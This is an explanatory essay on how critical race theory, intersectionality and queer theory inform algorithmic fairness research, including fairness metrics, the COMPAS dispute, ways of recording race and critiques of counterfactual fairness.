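# Critical race theory, intersectionality and queer theory in the study of algorithmic and technological inequity

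## What do the three theories claim, and what does fairness research measure?

Algorithmic fairness research defines, measures and tries to reduce unjust differences in how computing systems treat people. It developed around software that sorts people, such as programs that score borrowers, rank job applicants or estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most researchers start with a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law or the researcher rules out unjustified differences in treatment. They then compare how a system treats the groups defined by that attribute.

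Much of the criticism of that approach draws on three bodies of thought from outside computer science. Critical race theory, which US legal scholars began in the 1970s, treats racism as an ordinary product of institutions and law. Intersectionality is the view that systems of oppression such as racism and sexism shape one another, so nobody can understand them separately. Queer theory studies how societies produce norms of gender and sexuality, and questions the categories based on those norms. All three are older than algorithmic fairness research, and their founders wrote about courts, factories and families, not software.

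### Group fairness in one table of loans

Suppose a bank scores 100 loan applicants from group A and 100 from group B. It lends to everyone with a high score and refuses everyone with a low one. Suppose also that the bank knows which of the refused applicants would have repaid, although a real bank could not know this.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 48 | 24 |
| Approved, defaults | 12 | 6 |
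| Refused, would have repaid | 8 | 14 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 32 | 56 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Group fairness requires a chosen statistic to be equal across groups, so whether a system counts as fair depends on which statistic is used. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal approval rates. A bank that approves 60 percent of applicants from group A and 30 percent from group B fails this test.

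The bank also fails the test of equal error rates, which requires it to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in both groups. It refuses 8 of the 56 people in group A who would repay (14 percent) and 14 of the 38 in group B (37 percent). The opposite mistake, lending to someone who defaults, also favors group A, where 12 of 44 defaulters get a loan (27 percent), compared with 6 of 62 in group B (10 percent).

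Calibration requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. The bank is fair by this measure. High scorers repay 80 percent of the time in both group A (48 of 60) and group B (24 of 30), and low scorers in both groups would repay 20 percent of the time.

The bank could reach demographic parity by approving another 30 low scorers from group B. If they repaid at the usual 20 percent, the approval rates would match, but only 30 of group B's 60 borrowers would repay, compared with 48 of group A's 60. The bank would also be lending to 48 percent of the people in group B who would default, compared with 27 percent in group A. In 2016 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan proved a general version of this conflict. Unless the groups repay at the same rate or the predictions are perfect, no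 score can be calibrated and also balance its errors across the groups.

The table doesn't show why 56 people in group A would repay but only 38 in group B would, or who defined the groups. The theories address these two questions.

The table also covers only harms of allocation, which concern who gets a loan, a job or bail. In a 2017 lecture, Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, popularized the distinction between these and harms of representation, which concern how a system portrays people. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) collects some examples of representational harm. Journalists at *Wired* found in 2024 that image generators drew queer people stereotypically, for instance with purple hair, and the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie found that language models rarely wrote about LGBTQ+ relationships when he asked for stories about couples.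 These outputs do not directly deny anyone a loan, and comparing approval rates would not detect the harm.

### Critical race theory

By 1970 US law promised racial equality, but large racial gaps remained, and critical race theory began as an attempt to explain why. *Critical Race Theory for HCI*, an introduction by Ogbonnaya-Ogburu, Smith and colleagues for researchers in human-computer interaction, reports that the gaps persisted in figures from 2016 to 2018. Median Black, Hispanic and Native American incomes were about 65 percent of white income, and the median Black family owned 2 percent of the wealth of the median white family. The paper lists six tenets of the theory, including intersectionality, and warns that critical race theorists have never agreed on a single set of principles.

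One tenet of critical race theory is that racism is ordinary, meaning that it is a regular feature of institutions and is often sustained by people who bear no ill will. People who seldom experience racism tend to picture it as isolated acts by a bigoted minority. Gaps in income and wealth do not prove the theory's claim by themselves, since a gap can have several causes. Supporting the claim also requires explaining how inequality could persist after laws were passed against it.

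Freeman's *Legitimizing Racial Discrimination Through Antidiscrimination Law* (1978) contrasts two views of racial discrimination. To its victims, he argued, discrimination is a condition: lack of work, money and decent housing, along with always being seen as a member of a group. It ends when the condition ends. From the perpetrator perspective, discrimination is a set of acts by particular wrongdoers, and the law has done its job once it has stopped them. Freeman thought US law was hopelessly committed to the perpetrator perspective because it required plaintiffs to prove fault, which usually meant intent, and to prove that this fault had caused their particular deprivation. A Black family whose poor housing results from decades of decisions by banks, employers and officials, many of them now dead, can seldom prove either. Meanwhile, everyone not at fault counts as innocent and resents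 having to help remedy the harm.

Freeman also attacked color-blindness, the policy or belief that ignoring race is enough to treat people fairly. He argued that school segregation was wrong because of its purpose, and that the history of white people oppressing Black people made that purpose wrong. Calling race an irrational basis for assigning pupils doesn't explain the wrong, because sorting by race is entirely rational for a state that wants to keep Black and white children apart. Once lawyers drop the history, Freeman argued, the principle works against its original purpose, and a Black community that wants to stay out of an integration plan breaks the same rule as a segregationist school board. He added that the Supreme Court had never adopted the pure form of the color-blind theory and had several times upheld the use of race in remedies.

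Defenders of color-blind law reply, with some force, that a government allowed to classify by race for good ends keeps the power to do it for bad ones. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues themselves call the color-blind ideal admirable, but they object that it forbids race-conscious attempts to right old wrongs.

Bell (1980) offered a different explanation for the persistence of inequality in *Brown v. Board of Education and the Interest-Convergence Dilemma*. *Brown* is the 1954 decision in which the Supreme Court ended state-mandated segregation in public schools. Black plaintiffs had been challenging segregated schools for a hundred years, but courts had only told school districts to make the facilities equal. Bell attributed the change in 1954 to interest convergence, the principle that Black people's interest in equality prevails only when it coincides with the interests of white people.

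Bell pointed to three such interests. Ending segregation helped the United States compete with communist countries for the loyalty of the third world, an argument that lawyers for the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and for the federal government made at the time. It reassured Black Americans, including veterans who had returned from the Second World War to discrimination and violence. It also removed an obstacle to industry in the South. Under the same principle, Bell thought judges would refuse any remedy that threatened the status of middle- and upper-class whites. He saw this happen in the 1970s, when the Court restricted desegregation plans that joined a mostly Black city district to its white suburbs. He concluded that Black parents might do better to press for good schools, whether integrated or not.

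Bell admitted that his three points might look like weak proof. He also granted that some whites had acted on principle, though too few to bring about the reform. The harder problem is what counts as an "interest". Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, raises this question and notes that, for Bell, apparently not everything did. If any benefit to white people found afterwards counts, no reform could ever be evidence against the thesis. The thesis is better supported when somebody stated the interest before the decision, as the lawyers in *Brown* did with the Cold War.

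Another tenet is social construction, the claim that a category exists because of history and social practice, not nature, though its effects are real. Richard Delgado and Jean Stefancic, quoted in the University of Miami's *Critical Race Theory* (2020), describe races as categories "that society invents, manipulates, or retires when convenient". The claim is compatible with genetics. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues accept that physical characteristics have a genetic basis, but consider the divisions people base on them artificial.

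The theory's best-known method is the first-person account. In *Storytelling for Oppositionists and Others*, Delgado (1989) told one racially charged event as five different stories, examining after each what it included and left out. He argued that people build their social world from such stories, and that a stock version can pass for fact until someone tells a counterstory. The method rests on the belief that people who live with racism know things about it that others do not. Such an account can reveal a harm that nobody had thought to count, but it cannot establish how common that harm is.

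### Intersectionality

The term "intersectionality" comes from *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989) by Kimberlé Crenshaw, a legal scholar and a founder of critical race theory. She argued that courts, feminists and antiracist campaigners overlooked Black women because they all thought about discrimination along a "single axis", either race or sex. Her main example was a suit against General Motors.

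*DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*, a 1977 decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, sets out facts that the two sides hardly disputed. Before 1970 the company's St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. It kept women off most of the assembly line, citing state laws that limited their working day to nine hours. The women it employed in the "cushion room", where workers made car seats, were all non-Black. In May 1970 the plant began to disregard those laws. It hired 6 Black women for production that year, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. Late in 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 workers, under 2 percent, were Black women. According to figures before the court, Black women made up nearly 22 percent of the metropolitan area's population.

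In January 1974, during a recession, the plant cut its workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, about one worker in four. A union agreement required it to lay off the most recently hired workers first. The layoffs reached everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in production. The only Black woman who kept her job was the janitor. Emma DeGraffenreid had applied in 1968, got a job in June 1973 and lost it seven months later. She and four other Black women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on discrimination in employment. They argued that the seniority rule, though it mentioned neither race nor sex, continued the effects of the plant's past exclusion of Black women.

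The trial judge refused to let the women combine their grounds. They could sue over race, sex, or either in the alternative, "but not a combination of both", because he thought anything more would give them a "super-remedy" that Congress had never intended. He then rejected the sex claim, reasoning that General Motors had employed women before Title VII took effect, so its seniority system could not be perpetuating an exclusion of women. He thought the race claim was viable but wanted it joined to another suit about racial discrimination at the company generally. The women objected that theirs was not purely a race claim. When the judge in the other suit refused to take it, the trial judge dismissed the whole action.

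Neither claim alone could have shown what had happened to them. A sex claim compares women with men, and the white women in the cushion room were enough to show that the company hired women. A race claim compares Black workers with white ones, and the Black men whom the company had hired would hide the exclusion in the same way. The exclusion is plain only when someone looks at Black women as a group. Computer scientists use the term "fairness gerrymandering" for the equivalent in software, where a system passes a fairness test on each attribute alone but fails it on their combinations. Crenshaw concluded that the law protected Black women only so far as their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

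The case is weaker evidence about US law as a whole than its fame suggests. The appeal judges did not fully accept the trial judge's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions on seniority, they upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. By 1980 another appeals court had held that Title VII does protect Black women, as Crenshaw notes in a footnote. But she argued that even sympathetic courts treated such claims as departures from the norm. She pointed out that a white man who sues over "reverse discrimination" also brings a combined claim, since his employer has disadvantaged neither white women nor Black men. She could find no court that had rejected such a claim for combining race and sex.

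Courts made the opposite mistake in two other cases. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, a Black woman complained that her employer had passed her over for promotion. White men held at least 70 percent of the first-level supervisory posts and Black women never more than 2.2 percent. The court would not let her represent all women, because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female". She therefore could not rely on the statistics for women in general, and the numbers for Black women alone were so small that promoting just two would have brought them up to their expected share. Anyone who tests software on small subgroups has the same problem. In *Payne v. Travenol*, Black women proved extensive racial discrimination at a pharmaceutical plant, but the court had already confined their suit to Black women and gave Black men no share in the remedy.

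Crenshaw seemed to object in one case that courts treated Black women as the same as others, and in the next that courts treated them as different. She acknowledged this apparent contradiction and answered it with an analogy to traffic. Cars enter an intersection from every direction, and one driver or several may cause an accident there. A Black woman may likewise face discrimination similar to that faced by white women, by Black men, or both at once. She may also face a form specific to Black women that adding racism to sexism would not predict. A court that requires her to identify a single source of discrimination before it grants relief will often leave her without a remedy.

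A second image in the paper, quoted less outside law, concerns remedies. Crenshaw imagined a basement full of people standing on one another's shoulders, with those who have every disadvantage at the bottom and those who have only one just under the ceiling. The people in the room above open a hatch for anyone who can say that they would be upstairs too "but for" one thing, so those with a single disadvantage climb through.

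The idea of intersectionality is older than Crenshaw's name for it. In 1977 the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group in Boston, published a statement that described racial, sexual, heterosexual and class oppression as interlocking. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins generalized this idea in *Black Feminist Thought* (1990). Her term "matrix of domination" refers to how a society as a whole organizes its intersecting oppressions. Most people hold a mixed position in the matrix. A white woman, for example, is advantaged by race and disadvantaged by sex. Collins later distinguished four domains in which power works: large institutions such as law and the labor market, the rules and surveillance of bureaucracies, culture, and everyday dealings between people.

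The shift from Crenshaw to Collins affects what researchers need to measure. Adding a column for Black women to the loan table would meet part of Crenshaw's complaint, but it would not show how the institutions around the bank produced the difference. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) apply Collins's framework to AI in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They locate power in the choices developers make about how to design a system, what data to collect, where to deploy it and which definition of fairness to adopt.

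### Queer theory

Queer theory took shape around 1990, mainly in philosophy and literary studies. Its most influential idea is performativity, which the philosopher Judith Butler set out in *Gender Trouble* (1990). Butler argued that repeated acts and speech produce gender, which does not exist before them. Butler later explained the idea through the philosopher J. L. Austin's work on sentences that bring about what they describe, as when a registrar pronounces two people married. A midwife who says "It's a girl" appears to report a fact. On Butler's account, the midwife also sets off a long series of acts: parents choose a name and clothes, teachers correct the child's behavior, and officials record the sex on a passport. Butler argued that this repetition makes gender look like an inner nature that the acts merely express.

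In Butler's account, people do not freely choose a gender, because gender norms exist before any individual and other people punish those who get them wrong. But the norms last only as long as people repeat them, and since no repetition is exact, they can change. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected in 1999 that Butler had substituted symbolic subversion for work to improve laws and material conditions. Her objection is more about the remedies the theory can offer than about its account of how gender arises.

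Heteronormativity is the treatment of heterosexuality as the natural and expected condition, in institutions as well as in opinions. The literary scholar Michael Warner brought the term into use in 1991. Cisnormativity is the assumption that everyone's gender matches the sex recorded at birth. Such norms also affect people who are not queer. Taylor and colleagues point out that the expected timetable of monogamous marriage and then children affects anyone who departs from it, including straight people who never marry.

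The feminist theorist Sara Ahmed took the "orientation" in "sexual orientation" literally. In *Queer Phenomenology* (2006) she observed that a thing looks straight when it is "aligned with other lines", and looks queer when it falls out of line. She used the term "straightening devices" for whatever keeps lines straight. Her examples range from routine harassment to colonialism, because she regarded whiteness as the same kind of alignment. Taylor and colleagues extend the idea to technology, which directs its users toward some actions and away from others. For example, a web form with no option for some people's gender works smoothly for most users, and its assumption becomes visible only when someone cannot fill it in. Ahmed's later work adds "queer use", the use of a thing in ways or by people its designers did not intend, as when birds nest in a postbox.

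### The dispute over categories

Writers in all three traditions distrust whatever is treated as the neutral case. Crenshaw found that white women were treated as representing women in general, and that courts did not see white men as a group combining race and sex at all. Ahmed's straight line goes unnoticed because so much else is aligned with it. Writers in all three traditions would also deny that equalizing one statistic makes the bank just, since using that statistic means accepting as given the conditions in which the applicants earned, borrowed and inherited.

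The theorists disagree about the groups themselves. Critical race theorists still need the word "race", though they hold that people invented it. Without a record of who is Black, nobody can show that the bank turns away creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones. The plaintiffs in *DeGraffenreid* lost in the trial court partly because the judge would not recognize the group they belonged to. In *Mapping the Margins* (1991), Crenshaw defended group names, arguing that a constructed category still has consequences and that the people who suffer them can organize under its name.

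Queer theorists distrust the naming of identity categories. Butler wrote in an essay the same year that these categories tend to be used to regulate people, even when the people they describe rally around them. Recording who is gay or transgender also means deciding what counts as gay or transgender, and it leaves out people who fit none of the available answers.

The two positions overlap. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues warn against treating any group as having a fixed essence, and queer activists campaign under group names when a law threatens them. But the dispute has practical consequences for anyone who wants to test the bank, because someone has to record a gender for every applicant before approval rates can be compared by gender.

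## What changes when race is treated as a social relation and not a fixed trait?

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, analyzed COMPAS, a program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend in the following two years, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5 percent of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the program, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. This became the best-known dispute in algorithmic fairness research, and it involves the same conflict between equal error rates and calibration as the loan table.

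COMPAS did not use race as an input, so the journalists used labels from the Broward County Sheriff's Office, which had classed each defendant as Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. Northpointe and later researchers reanalyzed the same data. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) asked how the office had chosen each label. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists, told them in 2019 that he did not know, and they did not have an answer either. Someone in the county may well have known, but by then some 700 scholarly works had cited the original story without settling the question. Some police forces ask the person, some copy a state record and others go by appearance. The sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and colleagues that one person's race can change between records within a single jurisdiction.

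### The argument against treating race as an attribute

Hanna and her three co-authors, all then at Google, start from the premise that race is a social construction. The history of official racial classification in the United States supports this premise. In 1922 the Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not Caucasian. A year later it refused Bhagat Singh Thind, from Punjab, because the judges did not consider him white, even though he counted as Caucasian. The 1890 census had a category for people with one Black grandparent, which later censuses dropped. Census workers decided people's race until 1960, after which people decided for themselves. A federal directive of 1977 set standard racial and ethnic categories for government agencies, and a 1997 revision allowed people to choose more than one race.

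Hanna and colleagues infer from this history that race is a relation between people, not a property of one person. Being a tenant is similar, since nobody is a tenant by nature or without a landlord. On this view, people are Black or white because institutions sort them that way and give the groups unequal standing.

If race is a social relation, researchers can't read it off a person as they would a temperature. They have to operationalize it, which means turning the abstract concept into something they can record and count. They can do this with several measures, which can produce different results for the same person.

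Hanna and colleagues also claim that fairness researchers seldom choose a measure deliberately. Researchers typically treat race as one variable with a few values, and they define fairness so that any group could take the place of any other.

Hanna and colleagues argue that treating race as a fixed trait hides the causes of unfairness. An analyst who thinks of race this way will tend to look for what is different about Black defendants, and may overlook what police, courts and landlords did to them. Public health researchers have increasingly moved from studying the effects of race to studying the effects of racism, and Hanna and colleagues want fairness researchers to do the same. They cite a study by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of predictive policing, in which software directs officers to places or people it rates as high risk. The researchers examined 13 US jurisdictions and found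 that in nine of them the software used data from years when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. One can see this problem without comparing the software's results by race.

This last step is the weakest, because a column labeled "race" does not commit the analyst to any theory of what race is. ProPublica used the sheriff's labels without questioning them, and its readers could still blame policing for the gap. Hanna and colleagues accept part of this point, because they support reporting a system's results separately for each group. But they object to making equality of one statistic the goal, as though the groups differed only in name. They ask researchers to collect several measures of race where possible, explain their categories, and begin from the experience of the people a system harms.

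### Five ways to record a person's race

The sociologist Wendy Roth has distinguished several dimensions of race, and Hanna and colleagues adapt her list. Each dimension suits different research questions.

| Dimension | Usual way to record it | Outcomes it may suit |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity: how people see themselves | An open question | Voting, political mobilization, social networks |
| Self-classification: the box people tick on a form | A question with fixed options | Population change, rates of illness |
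| Observed race: what others take a person to be | An interviewer's judgment | Discrimination, segregation, treatment by police and courts |
| Reflected race: what people think others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination, how people come to identify themselves |
| Phenotype: skin color, hair and facial features | An interviewer's rating or a physical measurement | The same outcomes as observed race |

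A man whose parents came from the Dominican Republic may describe himself as Dominican and tick "Hispanic" on a form. A police officer across the street may take him for Black, while a landlord who hears his accent on the telephone may not. Roth therefore divides observed race into judgments by sight, which suit the study of racial profiling, and judgments that also draw on accent or surname, which are better for studying discrimination in jobs and housing.

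*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) describes a lawsuit that the choice of how to measure race helped decide. The US Department of Justice accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of targeting Latino drivers. To estimate how many of the drivers who broke traffic laws were Hispanic, its expert had two observers sit in parked cars and note which offenders looked Hispanic. The judge excluded the study in 2015 as "totally subjective", and the government lost the case. The judge had some reason to worry about reliability, since the observers had no written standard. But a deputy choosing which car to stop also has only the driver's appearance to go by, so observed race was the right thing to measure, even though asking drivers how they identified would have been more orderly.

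The result of a fairness test can depend heavily on who classifies the defendants by race. Suppose that 200 defendants do not reoffend, and that 100 describe themselves as Black and 100 as white. A risk program flags 40 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones, a gap of 20 percentage points. If arresting officers recorded 20 of the Black defendants as white, and an analyst has only the officers' records, the gap the analyst finds depends on how many of those 20 people the program flagged.

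| Flagged among the 20 | Flagged, recorded as Black | Flagged, recorded as white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 of 80 (45%) | 24 of 120 (20%) | 25 points |
| 8 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 28 of 120 (23%) | 17 points |
| 12 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 32 of 120 (27%) | 8 points |

In the middle row, the program flags the 20 people at the same rate as other Black defendants. The gap still shrinks, because the white column now includes people from a group that the program flags more often. The gap grows only if the program flags six or fewer of the 20. That could happen if officers tended to record light-skinned Black defendants as white, since several studies have found that courts treat lighter-skinned Black people more leniently than darker-skinned ones. An analyst who has only the officers' records cannot tell which row applies.

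Different measures of race suit different questions, so it would be a mistake to treat the self-reported gap as the true one and the others as errors. If officers recorded what they saw, their labels measure observed race, which on Roth's account suits a study of how police and courts treat people. Self-report is better for studying how the burden falls on people who consider themselves Black. Analysts go wrong when they use one measure to answer the other question, or when they don't know which measure their data contain.

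The outcome under study may also change a person's race. The sociologists Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner reported that people who lose a job or go to prison become more likely to identify as Black or to be classified as Black by others. If so, an arrest could change the recorded race that an analyst later uses to explain arrests. Other sociologists have replied that Saperstein and Penner mistook measurement error for change, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

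Ordinary survey categories are still useful when race is treated as a social relation. The sociologists Junia Howell and Michael Emerson compared five ways of measuring race and found that each gave a different picture of American inequality. A simple question asking people to place themselves in one of five groups best explained differences in income, housing and health.

### Racial categories in sixty fairness papers

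Hanna and colleagues offered little systematic evidence that fairness researchers neglect the racial categories they use. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) provided some in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*. They collected all 60 full papers on fairness that mentioned race at FAccT, the field's leading conference, from 2018 to 2020, and one author read each of them line by line.

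In 24 of the papers, race served only as an example or a general topic. The other 36 gave it some formal role. Of those 36, 12 left the racial categories for users of the method to define, and 24 named specific categories. The papers that named categories used 14 different sets. The most common set, Black and white, appeared in 11 papers, and no paper used the exact scheme of the US census. Only three papers explained how they handled multiracial people. One gave them their own category, one put them under "other" and one left them out.

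Thirteen of the 60 papers gave any reason for their choice. That figure overstates the neglect, since a paper that mentions race in passing has no categories to justify. Of the 24 papers that named categories, nine gave a reason. Some reasons were technical. One group of researchers divided people into "White" and "not White" because some of the algorithms they were comparing could handle only two groups. Another group had no data on race or any similar attribute, so they used the first two-valued variable in the dataset as a substitute.

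The counts support some of Hanna and colleagues' complaints better than others. The 12 papers with blank categories treat racial groups as interchangeable with any other groups. But only 10 percent of the 60 papers described race in terms of visible differences and 3 percent in terms of ethnic origin, while 45 percent described it as a legally protected category. Few researchers wrote as though race were biological, and most didn't discuss what it was.

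Racial categories can reasonably vary, as Abdu and colleagues acknowledge, because the groups that matter differ from place to place. The variation becomes a problem when nobody explains it, since a company could then pick whichever categories make its system look fair. Their sample covers only what researchers wrote down for one conference in its first three years, and they do not generalize beyond it. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found little attention to the issue at the same conference. She proposed a standard form on which developers would record how they chose racial categories and assigned people to them.

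### Groups learned from segregation

Some critics object that documentation leaves racial categories in place. Benthall and Haynes (2019) describe a dilemma in *Racial categories in machine learning*. A system that ignores race will learn from data shaped by racial inequality and repeat that inequality, but a system that uses racial labels, even to correct unfairness, helps preserve categories whose purpose was to rank people. Benthall and Haynes hoped to avoid both problems by having a computer find the groups that segregation had created, without using data on anyone's race.

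Standard measures of segregation cannot do this, because they need racial labels from the start. The most common is the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ Σ |wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B|

Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in neighborhood i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If one neighborhood has 80 white and 20 Black residents and another has 20 and 80, D is 0.6, so 60 percent of one group, white or Black, would have to move for the two neighborhoods to have the same mix.

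Benthall and Haynes would instead start with facts about each person that lead others to assign them a race, such as skin color, social class and national origin. They would add these up for each neighborhood and calculate the first principal component, the weighted combination of features on which the neighborhoods differ most. Suppose that poor, dark-skinned people with Haitian parents live in some parts of a city, and richer, light-skinned people with European ancestors live in others. The component would give weight to all three features. The system would score every resident on it, divide them at a cutoff, and use the two groups in place of "Black" and "white" in a fairness test. A second version uses people's social networks instead of their neighborhoods.

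Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested this method. They admit that the groups might not match any recognized race, but they would count that as a discovery because it could reveal discrimination that nobody had named. The mismatch could also hide racial discrimination. If neighborhoods differed mainly by income, the method would produce a rich group and a poor one. A bank that turned away well-off Black applicants could then pass the test, because those applicants would be in the same group as well-off white ones.

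Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but reject the proposed solution. They argue that although race is a social construction, people and institutions still act on it, so replacing it with something similar evades the problem. They also doubt that groups derived from housing would suit a study of courts or employers, where race works differently. And they expect people to treat the new groups as races. Geneticists have warned for years that ancestry is not race, but customers of ancestry-testing companies still read their results as evidence of their race.

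### Changing a person's race and nothing else

The dispute over explanation is harder than the one over describing people, because many tests of discrimination depend on what would have happened to someone of a different race. American courts have used this kind of test. An essay in *Phenomenal World* (2019) quotes a ruling that the computer scientist Judea Pearl used to support his definition of discrimination. The central question in the ruling was whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different "and everything else had been the same".

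Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and three colleagues proposed in 2017, turns a version of this question into a test for software. Under this test, a system treats a person fairly if it would have made the same prediction had that person belonged to another group. This is more demanding than changing the entry in the race column and checking whether the prediction changes. COMPAS would pass that simpler test automatically because it has no race column.

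To apply counterfactual fairness, a researcher first draws a causal diagram, with arrows showing which factors influence which. Suppose a Black loan applicant earns $40,000, and the diagram implies that racial disadvantage has lowered that income by $8,000. The researcher changes the applicant's race to white, raises the income to $48,000 and runs the lending program again. If the program rejected the original application but approves this one, it fails the test, even though it never used race. In a variant of the method, the researcher decides which arrows are acceptable and counts only the effects along the other arrows.

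Those decisions can determine the result. A well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s found that the university accepted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within departments, women did about as well as men and sometimes slightly better, but women were more likely to apply to departments with few places. Pearl treats the direct effect of sex on admission as discrimination and separates it from the indirect effect through choice of department. By that definition, the nine-point gap shows little or no discrimination.

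In the most famous name-swapping test, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Résumés with names such as Emily Walsh and Greg Baker received about 50 percent more calls from employers than those with names such as Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones. Researchers now run similar tests on language models.

Statisticians had long been uneasy about describing such results as effects of race. In the branch of statistics that Donald Rubin and Paul Holland developed, a cause must be something a researcher could in principle change, and nobody can give a grown person a different race. Timing is also a problem, because a person's schooling, speech and income all come after birth, and race may have influenced each of them. A researcher who compares only Black and white people with equal incomes has removed part of the effect of race.

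Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid both problems by studying the person who makes the decision. They treat the employer's perception of the applicant's race as the cause, and a researcher can change that perception by changing the name on the résumé. Anything that happened before the employer read the résumé counts as background, which the researcher may hold constant. This narrows the idea of discrimination, because the employer is not held responsible for the history that gave the applicants different schools.

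### The objection that nothing stays constant

Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, thinks this solution misses the real difficulty. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy used white makeup to change his apparent race, and little else, and went around New York, where a shopkeeper gave him a newspaper for free. She accepts that researchers can stage such encounters, but denies that they present the decision-maker with two people who differ only in race.

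Her main example is a high school diploma. A researcher lists one on the résumés of a Black applicant and a white applicant to make the two equal. But segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but the employer may then wonder how the Black applicant came to attend it. A diploma from an integrated school would be unusual in many cities. In each version, the researcher has to judge what would make the applicants equal, which requires knowing a good deal about race in America.

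Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a similar objection to causal diagrams in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* These diagrams assume modularity, which means a researcher can change one arrow without changing the others. The assumption works for separate things, such as a rock and the window it breaks, but fails when one thing is part of what makes another what it is. Belief in the pope's authority, for example, is part of what Catholicism is, not a cause of it or merely an effect. If all Catholics gave up that belief and went to synagogue on Saturdays, a node labeled "Catholic" would no longer refer to the same thing.

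They argue that sex and race are partly made up of social relations. In the Berkeley case, the link between men and mathematics is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a society like ours. A researcher who asks how the university would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men is asking about a different society, where sex might matter less or in other ways. The answer may not reveal whether the university discriminates in ours.

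Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who dislikes attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that worries lawmakers. It would become so if people with attached earlobes were generally poorer and teachers steered them away from mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the wider social pattern makes the act discriminatory, so a method that isolates the trait from that pattern removes what it was meant to detect.

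The example shows that a causal effect is not enough to establish discrimination. The lawsuit over Harvard admissions shows the same thing with real numbers. The plaintiffs' expert calculated that a male Asian American applicant who was not disadvantaged and had a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than a 95 percent chance if it had treated him as Black. Kohler-Hausmann points out that someone could accept these figures and still deny that they show wrongful discrimination, because the disagreement is about what a university owes to whom.

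The example is less damaging to the name-swapping test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that a researcher can easily alter one feature of one person, for example by describing a job candidate as a Catholic who never goes to Mass. Swapping a name on a résumé is a change of this kind, and it leaves society and everything the name means in it unchanged. The objection has much more force against the invented white borrower with an income of $48,000, since researchers have to use the diagram to work out what that person's life would have been like.

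In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) cite experiments in which names common among Black Americans led people to make assumptions about class and criminal records as well as race. Researchers must decide whether the assumption of poverty is part of perceiving someone as Black or a separate influence to remove. Many remove it and describe the rest as the effect of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that the decision is a moral choice about which assumptions an employer may act on. They maintain that researchers can test for discrimination as long as they state and defend such choices.

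### The replies

Some defenders of causal methods think the objection rests on confusing what people can do with what they can define. The economist James Heckman argued that a researcher can define the effect of race even if no data could reveal its size. Pearl holds that a researcher may set a variable to a new value in a model even if no one could change it in practice. These answers address the statisticians' worry about manipulation, but not Kohler-Hausmann's objection that "the same person, but white" has no clear meaning.

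Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, agree with the critics that race is a social construction, and infer that it must have parts. They describe it as a bundle that includes skin color, name, dialect, neighborhood and much else, and argue that a researcher can change some of these even if nobody can change the whole. They recommend two kinds of study. In the first, the researcher shows people a racial cue, such as a name or a photograph, and measures how they respond. In the second, the researcher looks within a single racial group and measures the effect of something that varies there, for example by comparing Black families who moved to a different neighborhood with similar Black families who stayed. Sen and Wasow caution that in the first kind of study, the experimenter controls the cue but not what the other person perceives.

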